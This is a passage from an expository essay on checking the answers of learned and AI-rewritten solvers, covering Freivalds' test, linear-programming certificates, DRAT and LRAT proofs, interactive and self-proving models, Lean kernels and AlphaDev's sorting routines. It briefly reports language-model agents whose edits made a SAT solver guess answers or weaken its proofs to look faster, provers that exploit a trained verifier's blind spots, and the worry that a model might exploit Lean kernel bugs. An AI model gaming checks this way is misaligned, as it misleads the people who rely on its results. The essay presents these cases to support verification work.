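Matrix multiplication is a good problem for a checker because the fast methods are complicated. Given $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and a claimed product $C$, Freivalds' 1977 test uses a random vector $r$ of 0s and 1s to check whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which always holds if $C$ is correct. The test takes three matrix-vector multiplications, about $3n^2$ steps, and never forms the product $AB$.

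Suppose $C$ is not the product $AB$, and let $D = AB - C$. Some row of $D$ has a non-zero entry, say in position $\ell$. Fix all the random entries of $r$ except $r_\ell$. Changing $r_\ell$ from 0 to 1 changes the product of that row with $r$, so at most one of the two values makes that product zero. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and $k$ independent repetitions all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take 60 million and accept a wrong product with probability less than one in a million.

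This bound holds even if only one of the million entries is wrong. Recomputing 20 random entries would miss that error 99.998% of the time. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, as *Lecture 11* also does for its version with real numbers. A learned solver usually returns decimals that are all slightly off, so the exact test would reject its answers. The user then has to choose a tolerance and work out which errors the test can miss as a result.

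Optimisation problems are harder to check, because calling an answer the best is also a claim about every alternative. A linear program, for example, maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Suppose the quantity is $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the constraints are $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$, $x_1 \le 3$ and $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$. A solver returns $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, with value 11. Substitution confirms that this point satisfies the constraints, but not that 11 is the maximum. The certificate for that is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1, because adding twice the first constraint to the second gives $3x_1 + 2x_2 \le 11$ for every permitted point.

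In general, the program is to maximise $c^T x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. The multipliers form a vector $y \ge 0$ with $y^T A \ge c^T$, which is a permitted solution of what is called the dual program. Then

$$c^T x \;\le\; y^T A x \;\le\; y^T b,$$

so if the two ends are equal, no permitted $x$ can do better. Here too rounding causes trouble, because commercial solvers compute with rounded decimals and the two ends rarely match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy. The solver also reports which variables and constraints determine its solution, and the checker recomputes both $x$ and $y$ from this information in exact fractions.

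An inexact certificate is still useful if $y$ meets its own constraints. With multipliers 2.1 and 1, the example gives an upper bound of 11.4, which proves that the solver's answer is within 0.4 of the best possible. This suits learned solvers, since a network's guess at $y$ only has to be good enough to give a useful bound. Without $y$, a user can check that a network's plan is permitted and compute its value, but cannot tell how far that value is from the best possible.

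### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and checking it takes time proportional to the length of the formula. NeuroSAT and QuerySAT may perform worse than local search, but any assignment they produce that passes this check is as valid as one found by another method.

"Unsatisfiable" needs a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a tiny example with four clauses:

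1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

The proof adds two more clauses. Clause 5 is "$x$". To check it, suppose that $x$ is false. Then clause 1 forces $y$ to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so $x$ must be true. Clause 6 is the empty clause, which contains no literals and so can never hold. To check it, start with clause 5, which makes $x$ true. Clause 3 then forces $y$ to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Therefore, no assignment satisfies the original clauses.

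To check each new clause, the checker assumes it is false and follows the forced values until some clause fails. Conflict-driven solvers derive their learned clauses by the same kind of forcing, so a solver can produce a proof just by writing down each clause as it learns it. The proof does not record why the solver branched on one variable rather than another, so the checker can ignore those decisions, which account for most of a modern solver's complexity.

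The standard format for such proofs is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines a proof as a list of clause additions and deletions that contains the empty clause. Deletions need no check, since removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. They speed up the checker by leaving it fewer clauses to process.

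DRAT also allows the solver to add a clause $C$ that does not follow from the others, as long as adding it cannot remove the last solution. To ensure this, $C$ must contain a literal $l$ such that, for every clause $D$ containing "not $l$", the clause made of $C$ and the rest of $D$ passes the forcing check. Then, if an assignment satisfies all the existing clauses but not $C$, every such $D$ has a true literal other than "not $l$". We can therefore make $l$ true, which satisfies $C$ and keeps the existing clauses satisfied. Solvers use this rule to introduce new variables as abbreviations or to skip symmetric cases.

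A satisfying assignment is never longer than the list of variables, but proofs can be enormous. For example, the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether we can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Solvers proved that we cannot. The original DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes, according to *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026). *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second run, split into a million cases. Solving the cases took 508 days of processor time, and checking the proofs took 2,608, about five times as long. Adding hints for the checker took another 871 days and increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

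Much of a proof can be unnecessary. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) settled a question about tiling seven-dimensional space with cubes. The solver's proofs filled 224 gigabytes and added 6.2 billion clauses, but the checker needed only about a tenth of those clauses.

Checking now takes much less computation than it did then. In plain DRAT, the checker has to search for the clauses that force each value. The newer LRAT format lists them in order, as in "clause 5 follows from 1 and 2". The checker then doesn't have to search and can be a very small program, which makes it practical to prove the checker correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that LRAT checking is now faster than solving with CaDiCaL, a leading conflict-driven solver. CaDiCaL can write LRAT directly, so a checker can check the proof while the solver is still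 running.

But short proofs may not exist for every unsatisfiable formula. If every such formula had a proof of polynomial length in some system with an efficient checker, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most researchers believe they are not. Checking the proof also doesn't show whether the formula correctly represents the question about Pythagorean triples. If it doesn't, even a valid proof leaves that question unanswered.

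Suppose a network reads a formula and outputs only the word "unsatisfiable". With no evidence to check, a user can verify the answer only by working on the formula itself. A conventional solver could produce a proof, but then the network has contributed nothing. The network's record on past formulas gives at best an error rate. The same problem would arise with a conventional solver that printed only one word, which is why SAT competitions require proofs. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) adds that accepting a proof does not show that the solver is free of bugs or correct on other inputs. This hardly matters to somebody who checks every answer, because a bug can then cause a rejected answer or no answer, but not an accepted wrong one.

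### Solvers that language models rewrote

Proof checking makes it possible to let an unreliable programmer rewrite a solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, in which language-model agents did this for 70 cycles, starting from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another, which could edit any of hundreds of files, changed the code. If the new version passed the checks, it ran on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition across 800 processor nodes, and the agents received the results.

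The new version first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. It then ran on a larger set with known answers. For every "satisfiable" answer, the system checked the assignment by substituting it into the formula. For every "unsatisfiable" answer, an external program checked the DRAT proof. One wrong answer or invalid proof disqualified the version, however fast it was.

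Over the whole process, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, four produced answers or proofs that failed validation, and nine were much slower than before. Yu and colleagues also gave the agents written rules at the start, including one that a solver may never guess an answer. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven versions failed and eight became much slower. In such trials, some edits made the solver stop early and predict that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened proof production. An evaluation that measured only speed might well have rewarded both kinds of edit.

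The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas from the 2025 competition, none of which had been used in the rewriting. The competition's human-designed winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331, slightly more than their official 327 and 321, when Yu and colleagues ran all five solvers on their own machines. The comparison is strong because it used the best available baselines and gave every solver the same hardware and time limit. If they picked the three versions by their 2025 results, the comparison would somewhat overstate SATLUTION's advantage.

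These solvers are machine-found programs, so anyone can read them. But the agents added more than 10,000 lines, and the changes are so entangled that Yu and colleagues found it hard to measure what each one contributes. The developers still can't fully explain why the code is faster. This does not weaken the individual answers, because an assignment or a DRAT proof from SATLUTION is as easy to check as one from a human-written solver. No version that passed both stages misclassified a competition formula. That is good evidence that the solver is reliable, but a user with a new formula should still check the answer.

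In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) took a more restrictive approach with AutoModSAT. They built a modular solver and let a language model rewrite only seven functions, which control decisions such as when to restart the search and which variable to try next. One agent writes a function, another evaluates it and a third repairs code that fails. The system scores each candidate that runs successfully on its speed and keeps the better version. On 20 formulas about assigning program variables to processor registers, the resulting solver solved 18 within the time limit, while the leading solver Kissat solved four.

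Checking that a program runs successfully is a much weaker test than SATLUTION's validation of answers and proofs, since a program can run quickly and still be wrong. The restriction gives AutoModSAT some protection instead. A bad restart rule should only waste time, because the steps that derive new clauses stay the same. This is like the sorting program that can only swap items. But the protection is incomplete, because the functions are ordinary C++ code with access to the solver's shared variables, and a careless one could corrupt them. Sun and colleagues warn that one generated function stores data in a way that would cause problems in parallel solvers. Anyone who relies on an "unsatisfiable" result from such a solver should still want a proof.

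### When the conditions do not determine the answer

In all these problems, an answer that meets the stated conditions is correct by definition. Matrix completion is different, because the user wants the particular matrix that the visible entries came from. Consider two tables that each come from a matrix of rank 1, so that the second row is a multiple of the first:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & ? \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ ? & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

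In the left table, the second row starts with 2, so it is twice the first row and the missing entry must be 4. A checker that confirms the visible entries and the rank has therefore confirmed the hidden matrix. In the right table, rank 1 requires only that the two missing entries multiply to 4. They could be $t$ and $4/t$ for any non-zero $t$, such as 2 and 2, 1 and 4, or $-8$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. All of these answers pass the check, but at most one is the matrix that generated the data. A better checker or solver would not help, because the input does not contain the information needed to choose between them.

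The textbook method, nuclear-norm minimisation, does not solve this problem. On the right table, infinitely many completions reach the smallest possible nuclear norm, 5. On the left table, the method gives a wrong answer even though the right one is determined. Filling the gap with 4, the right answer, gives singular values 5 and 0, which sum to 5. Filling it with 1 gives 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so the method returns 1. We can certify that no completion has a smaller nuclear norm, because the nuclear norm of a 2-by-2 matrix is never smaller than the sum of its two off-diagonal entries, which is 4 here. This certificate is valid, but it doesn't show that the completion has the lowest possible rank. Checking the rank exposes the mistake, since the matrix with a 1 in the gap has rank 2.

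The same difficulty affects the 7-by-7 matrices of rank 2 on which Gopalani and colleagues trained their network. Each row of a rank-2 matrix depends on two weights, so a row with fewer than two visible entries leaves at least one weight free, and the same is true of columns. When each entry is hidden with probability 0.3, a given row has fewer than two visible entries about 0.4% of the time. With seven rows and seven columns, roughly 5% of the instances have at least one such row or column. No method can work out the hidden matrix in these instances from the visible entries and the rank alone. A network could still guess better than chance if it has learned which matrices the generator tends to produce, but a checker with only the visible entries cannot determine whether the guess is right.

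To conclude that a completion that passes the check is the true table, a user therefore needs to know that the true table has the stated rank and that only one matrix of that rank fits the visible entries. Algebra can sometimes show that only one matrix fits, as it does for the left table. For film ratings, however, the rank is an assumption about how viewers' tastes vary, and nobody can confirm it from one incomplete table.

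## Models that supply proofs of their answers

A network trained to output only the word "unsatisfiable" gives its user nothing to check. Developers could instead train a network to return evidence with each answer, such as a DRAT proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, which the user could verify with the same checker used for conventional solvers. The theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985, describes how much such evidence can establish. It also covers problems with no known short certificate, for which the user can check an answer by questioning the solver.

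### Provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a proposed answer, and then the verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier is a fast program that can use random numbers, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The protocol is complete if, on every input, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept the correct answer. It is sound if, on every input, no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong answer with probability greater than a small bound $s$. A certificate is the simplest case, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier sends nothing back.

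Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for all such pairs. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that uses questions instead. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its node labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. For example, one graph might be a path through four nodes and the other a triangle with a fourth node on its own. Both have three edges, but a prover can tell them apart under any labelling by looking for the triangle. If the two graphs are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the verifier picked, so any prover is right with probability one half in each round. A prover making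 a false claim would pass 23 rounds about once in eight million attempts.

More computing power would not help a dishonest prover here, because the message does not contain the information it needs. Soundness, like the guarantee of Blum's checkers, holds for every prover, including a trained network. The user has to trust only the verifier's code and the argument that the protocol is sound. In this example, the verifier must also keep its random choices secret until the prover has answered.

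In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof. One such problem is showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, even when every DRAT proof is enormous. But the theorem puts no limit on the prover's work, and an honest prover might need exponential time to answer the verifier's questions, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a trained network could act as the prover.

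### Training a network to prove its answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as a network that returns an answer and then acts as the prover for it. Fix a sound verifier $V$ and a test distribution $D$. The model $P$ is $\beta$-self-proving if

$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim P(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\,\big] \;\ge\; \beta.$$

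Since $V$ accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of the model's answers must be correct. The number $\beta$ is an average over $D$, so the model may rarely prove its answers on other kinds of input. Even on those inputs, $V$ still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, because soundness is a property of the verifier and holds on every input.

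Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides both of two given numbers. The certificate for a claimed GCD $y$ of $a$ and $b$ is a pair of whole numbers $u$ and $v$, possibly negative, called Bézout coefficients. The verifier confirms that $y$ divides both $a$ and $b$, and that $ua + vb = y$. To find the coefficients for 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

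$$46 = 1\cdot 39 + 7, \quad 39 = 5\cdot 7 + 4, \quad 7 = 1\cdot 4 + 3, \quad 4 = 1\cdot 3 + 1.$$

The last remainder, 1, is the GCD. Substituting backwards gives

$$1 = 4 - 3 = 2\cdot 4 - 7 = 2\cdot 39 - 11\cdot 7 = 13\cdot 39 - 11\cdot 46.$$

The coefficients are therefore $-11$ for 46 and 13 for 39. The verifier computes $507 - 506 = 1$, checks that 1 divides both numbers, and accepts, without needing any of these steps.

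No false certificate can pass this check, so the soundness error $s$ is zero. For example, a prover might claim that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1, when it is 53. Although 1 divides both numbers, $212u + 159v$ is always a multiple of 53 and can never equal 1. In general, every common divisor of $a$ and $b$ also divides $ua + vb$, so a common divisor of this form must be the greatest one.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the network learns to reproduce the correct answer followed by a proof that the verifier accepts, which here comes from Euclid's algorithm. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the network generates its own answers and proofs, and whenever the verifier accepts one, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. A network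 that never produces a valid proof would learn nothing this way, so they started from one that had already been through transcript learning. They also tried transcript learning with some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm written out before the proof. They tested each network on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer and accepted proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
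| Transcript learning | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

The network can answer correctly without being able to prove it. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the network's answers, and about 97% of those were correct. When the transcripts included intermediate steps, it rejected only 4%, and about a third of those were wrong. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and the user has to ask again or solve the problem some other way. Finding the GCD is probably easier than finding the coefficients that prove it, because most pairs have a small GCD and the network reads numbers in base 210, where the last digit shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides the number. There seems to be no similar shortcut for finding the coefficients.

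The networks that saw intermediate steps did not simply learn to carry out Euclid's algorithm. Their training data showed only the first few steps, yet they proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm can finish in that many steps. Nobody has worked out what they do instead, but a user can rely on an accepted proof without knowing.

Nobody needs a network for this problem, however, because Euclid's algorithm is fast and always right. Transcript learning requires a supply of valid proofs, most obviously from a program that already solves the problem. Where a network beats the textbook method, such a program may not exist or may be too slow. Amit and colleagues suggest building problems backwards from their solutions. To produce a large prime $p$ with a certificate, for example, a generator can choose the prime factors of $p - 1$, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime.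 They warn that a network may then learn patterns in how the generator builds problems, which would not help on other instances. Verifier feedback removes the need for ready-made proofs once the network can produce some valid proofs itself, but the run that used it took a month and four days, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with intermediate steps.

Large general-purpose models can already act as provers, and they too sometimes find the right method but fail to prove their answer. Shu and colleagues gave ten such models 100 tasks with fixed verifiers, including DRAT and Lean checkers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 on average over three runs. Shu and colleagues also analyzed the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions and found that Sol failed 16, including eight for which it had found the right method. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 14 of these tasks instead of 9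 when its instructions included practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission. Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so these scores are not typical success rates. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

### Verifiers that are themselves trained

A sound verifier requires a precise specification, and for many tasks nobody has one. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use the example of code that should do what an English description asks. Because they assume that turning the description into a formal specification is impractical, they train a verifier instead of writing one by hand.

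The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), in which two networks, a prover and a verifier, learn together. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts on labeled examples, and rewards the prover for convincing the verifier of a particular verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If this works, the verifier learns to ignore messages it cannot check, and the prover learns to send messages the verifier can check. The resulting protocol may not be mathematically sound, but it should at least make the verifier more reliable than it would be alone.

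Hammond and Adam-Day proved that even perfect play in the original game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, does not guarantee a proof system. They constructed a problem for which an optimal strategy for the verifier need not give a valid protocol, and a valid protocol need not be optimal. They designed games with more rounds to fix this, but training only approximates the best strategies and uses a finite set of examples. Minimising the verifier's average or worst-case error on those examples does not bound its error on every input against every prover.

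This loss matters most when the prover is good at optimising. Suppose a trained verifier gives the right verdict on 99% of test cases. A prover that keeps submitting programs until one passes, or that trains against the verifier, will tend to find cases the verifier gets wrong. The 99% rate does not apply to its submissions, because they do not come from the test distribution. The Bézout check rejects every false certificate, however many a prover tries.

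*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that a trained verifier can keep part of the guarantee. Under additional assumptions, the verifier rejects every false chain of reasoning, including those designed by a hostile prover, for most problem statements drawn from a fixed distribution. The guarantee does not cover problems from outside that distribution, and the user cannot tell from the verdict whether a particular problem is one of the exceptions, where the verifier may accept a false chain.

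### Two competing provers and one measurement

A verifier may also do better with two provers that disagree. Hammond and Adam-Day cite experiments in which a weak judge benefited more from a debate between two language models than from hearing one model alone, although the improvement over the judge's unaided accuracy was limited. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) proves much stronger results for the narrower question of which of two models is closer to the truth. In the paper's example, a researcher is choosing between two networks that predict how proteins interact. Each measurement of the truth requires making and imaging the proteins, so the researcher wants to take as few measurements as possible.

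The verifier, here called the learner, can query both models but knows nothing about how they work. Two provers help, and the learner knows that at least one of them is honest, but not which. The simplest protocol allows a small additive error. The learner draws random inputs and asks both provers for the two models' outputs and, where needed, the true values. If the provers agree, the values are correct, because at least one prover is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the learner checks one disputed value itself and from then on relies on the prover that was right about it.

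Random inputs rarely show which model is better when both are very accurate. Suppose model A is wrong on one input in a million and model B on two in a million, never on the same inputs. A test on 10,000 random inputs would probably find no errors. But B is wrong on two-thirds of the inputs where the models disagree, so testing a hundred of those would almost certainly show that A is better. These inputs are hard to find because they make up only three in a million, so the provers find them. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol that lets the learner make sure the inputs are a fair random sample of the disagreements, even though one prover may give false answers.

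When the models take $d$-bit inputs and all inputs are equally likely, the learner picks a model whose error rate is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the better one, except with a small constant probability. It makes one query to the ground truth and exchanges about $(1 + 1/\varepsilon^2) \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d)$ bits with the provers. With only one prover, the learner would need the true value at almost every input to do as well. For other input distributions and for errors that vary in size, the factor rises to $3 + \varepsilon$.

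The main obstacle is that the provers in general need time exponential in $d$. Canetti and colleagues proved that no protocol with a purely multiplicative guarantee can avoid this if problems such as 3-SAT take exponential time. The provers need far less time if the learner also tolerates a small additive error $\eta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, and ignoring constant factors, they run both models on about 100,000 inputs and measure the truth at about 100 of them, while the learner still makes only one query.

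I find the assumption of an honest prover harder to accept than the resources the protocol requires. Two companies promoting rival models have a reason to expose each other's false claims, and Canetti and colleagues expect such protocols often to work with competing provers even if neither is inherently honest. But if both rely on the same faulty instrument, they will report the same wrong values, and the learner will see no disagreement to resolve. The result also compares averages, so it helps in choosing a solver but not in checking a particular answer.

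### Lean proofs of machine-found results

A learned system can also find an algorithm and prove that it works on every input, so that each answer doesn't need its own proof. This became common in mathematics in 2026, mostly through Lean, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted proof assistant. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In interactive-proof terms, the Lean code is a one-message certificate and the kernel is the verifier.

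In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code. The model evidently makes mistakes, but that is no reason to doubt the theorems that Lean has checked.

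One of OpenAI's results concerns the speed of matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n \times n$ matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$. OpenAI lowered the exponent to $9/4 = 2.25$ in October, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026) describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* and leaves experts in the field to judge the long November argument. Other researchers soon gave their own proofs of the October result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November release includes a Lean proof that the exponent is exactly $9/4$.

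A learned system found this method, but anyone can now read the procedure and the argument for why it works, which makes it a textbook algorithm. Using it doesn't require running OpenAI's model, so there is no need to verify the model's weights. The proof covers matrices of every size, whereas a Bézout certificate covers one pair of numbers. The proof doesn't make the method useful in practice, because the exponent describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

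The guarantee depends on the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on flaws that could have let it accept false proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes the sudden rise in such discoveries to AI models, which had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Soundness is supposed to hold even against a dishonest prover, but a bug in the verifier's code can break it.

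Lean's developers responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with several separate kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, which Claude models wrote under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular, and compiler bugs could still affect con-leche. A false proof would now have to get past several programs written by different people, some in different languages. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

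Even a perfect kernel can verify only the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem someone intended. For example, if an engineer defined correct sorting only as returning a list in non-decreasing order, Lean would accept a proof of correctness for a program that always returns an empty list. A person would notice this mistake at once in a two-line definition, but a research result can depend on many definitions, and if an AI model wrote them, perhaps nobody has read them closely.

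The statement of the matrix result is short. A file separate from the proof defines which operations a method may use, how each is counted and what the method must output, and a tool called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. A mathematician can therefore read the file instead of the 111-page manuscript. Maier did so and found that the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the manuscript's lower bound also covers methods that divide. In principle, this leaves open whether division would help. Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, such as the real numbers, so the gap is small. But the Lean proof doesn't cover the manuscript's more exact claim that every method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions.

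A Lean file that comes with a paper may not match the paper's main claim this closely. Xena recommends running several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically applied these tests to OpenAI's October papers.

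## Checking every possible input

A Lean proof covers every input by argument. For some short programs, a computer can instead test every case in which the program could behave differently. Google DeepMind used this method to check the sorting routines that AlphaDev found. Library sorting functions split long lists into pieces and pass the smallest pieces to separate routines for three, four or five items. Programs call these routines so often that removing a single instruction can be worthwhile.

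*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) turned the search for such routines into a single-player game. The player writes a program one processor instruction at a time. An instruction can copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. After each turn, the system runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists. A neural network receives the program and the resulting contents of the registers and memory, and predicts which instructions are worth adding. A tree search explores those first. The reward depends on how well the program sorts the test lists and on how short or fast it is.

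AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written routine. For four items, both routines have 28 instructions, and for five, AlphaDev's has 42 instead of 46. DeepMind then translated the routines into C++ for LLVM's standard library. Sorting five items took up to 70% less time than with the library's old code, and sorting more than 250,000 items took about 1.7% less.

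The 70% gain also depends on the choice of baseline. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute it partly to a new trick and partly to code without branches, which are jumps that depend on the data and can slow a processor down. Human-designed sorting routines without branches already existed, so the 70% overstates what the learned search added. The gain on long lists varied, and sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers on an Intel processor became 1.2% slower. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) wrote a plain C++ routine for sorting three items and found that AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29% longer across several machines.

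### Thirteen cases for three items

Three 32-bit numbers can form $2^{96}$ different lists, far too many to test. But AlphaDev's sorting routines do no arithmetic on the items. They only compare and copy them. On the lists 5, 900, 12 and 1, 3, 2, every comparison comes out the same way, so the program makes the same copies and puts the items in the same positions. If it sorts one of these lists correctly, it must also sort the other. One test for each possible ordering is therefore enough, and for three items there are 13:

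- all different: 1,2,3; 1,3,2; 2,1,3; 2,3,1; 3,1,2; 3,2,1
- the two smallest equal: 1,1,2; 1,2,1; 2,1,1
- the two largest equal: 1,2,2; 2,1,2; 2,2,1
- all equal: 1,1,1

A program of this kind that passes all 13 tests sorts every list of three integers. The same holds for floating-point numbers, except for the special value "not a number", which is neither smaller than, equal to, nor larger than anything else. Four items have 75 orderings and five have 541, and Mankowitz and colleagues needed 4,683 for six and 47,293 for seven.

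The check should include inputs with ties, because a sorting program can fail on those alone, even though the order of equal items doesn't matter. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (justine, 2023) lists a correct routine for three items $a$, $b$, $c$. Before its last comparison, the largest item is already in third place, the first place still holds $a$, and the second holds $q = \min(a, \max(b,c))$. The routine also keeps $p = \min(b,c)$ in a spare register. If $q \ge p$, it copies $p$ into the first place, and otherwise it copies $p$ into the second.

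Suppose a programmer changes "$q \ge p$" to "$q > p$" and leaves the other condition as it was. The routine still passes all six of those tests, because $p$ and $q$ differ when the three items are all different. But on the list 2, 1, 1, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so neither copy happens. The 2 stays in first place, and the output is 2, 1, 2.

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. If it correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list, so only those lists need checking. To see why, suppose a network fails on some list and puts a larger item $y$ before a smaller item $x$. If we replace every item that is at least $y$ by 1 and every other item by 0, no two items reverse their order. The network's new output is therefore the old output with the same replacements, and it is wrong because it has a 1 before a 0. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research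 agent that looked for a smaller sorting network for 31 items. It found none, but it could check a candidate on all $2^{31}$ lists of 0s and 1s, about two billion, in 8 to 15 seconds. Checking every ordering of 31 different items would require more than $10^{33}$ lists.

Testing only lists of 0s and 1s isn't enough to verify AlphaDev's programs in general, because their instructions compare and copy values in separate steps. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but fails to sort 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that testing 0s and 1s is enough if every conditional copy involves only values within the range of the two values last compared, and found a way to check this condition using only 0s and 1s. With this restriction, six items need 64 tests and seven need 128, which let them extend the search to eight items.

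### A routine that seems to get the order wrong

The new trick in AlphaDev's code is what DeepMind calls the swap move. To sort $A$, $B$, $C$, a standard network first puts $B$ and $C$ in order. Its remaining steps then output

$$\min(A,B,C), \quad \max(\min(A,C),B), \quad \max(A,C).$$

Since $B \le C$ by this point, the smallest of the three is $\min(A,B)$. AlphaDev used this shorter expression and saved an instruction. Without the earlier step, the shortened code turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, losing the 1. Of the 13 possible orderings, it is correct on the eight where $B \le C$ and wrong on the other five.

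Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, describe the move as a shortcut that looks like a mistake. When justine translated the published code and ran it on 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3. The function assumes that the last two items are already in order, as a comment in LLVM's source code states. The translation reversed the comparisons, so it needed the second item to be at least as large as the third. An exhaustive test therefore has to cover exactly the inputs that the rest of the program can supply. A test that includes other inputs can reject correct code. Code that passes can still give wrong answers if a programmer reuses it without its precondition.

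### Finding the same routines without a neural network

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found routines like AlphaDev's with a conventional search. Their program tracks what a partial routine does to every ordering of $n$ different items. It gives up on a routine that has overwritten an item everywhere, or that can't finish within the remaining number of instructions. It also merges partial routines that leave the same values in the registers. These are the times to find a routine:

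| Items | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

For five items, the search was about 100 times faster than AlphaDev, and it ran on an ordinary computer instead of a cluster of specialised processors. AlphaDev's code is not public, so the comparison relies on the times DeepMind reported. The search's fast setting also discards routines that look unpromising, so it could miss the shortest one. Still, these results suggest that finding routines this small doesn't require a neural network.

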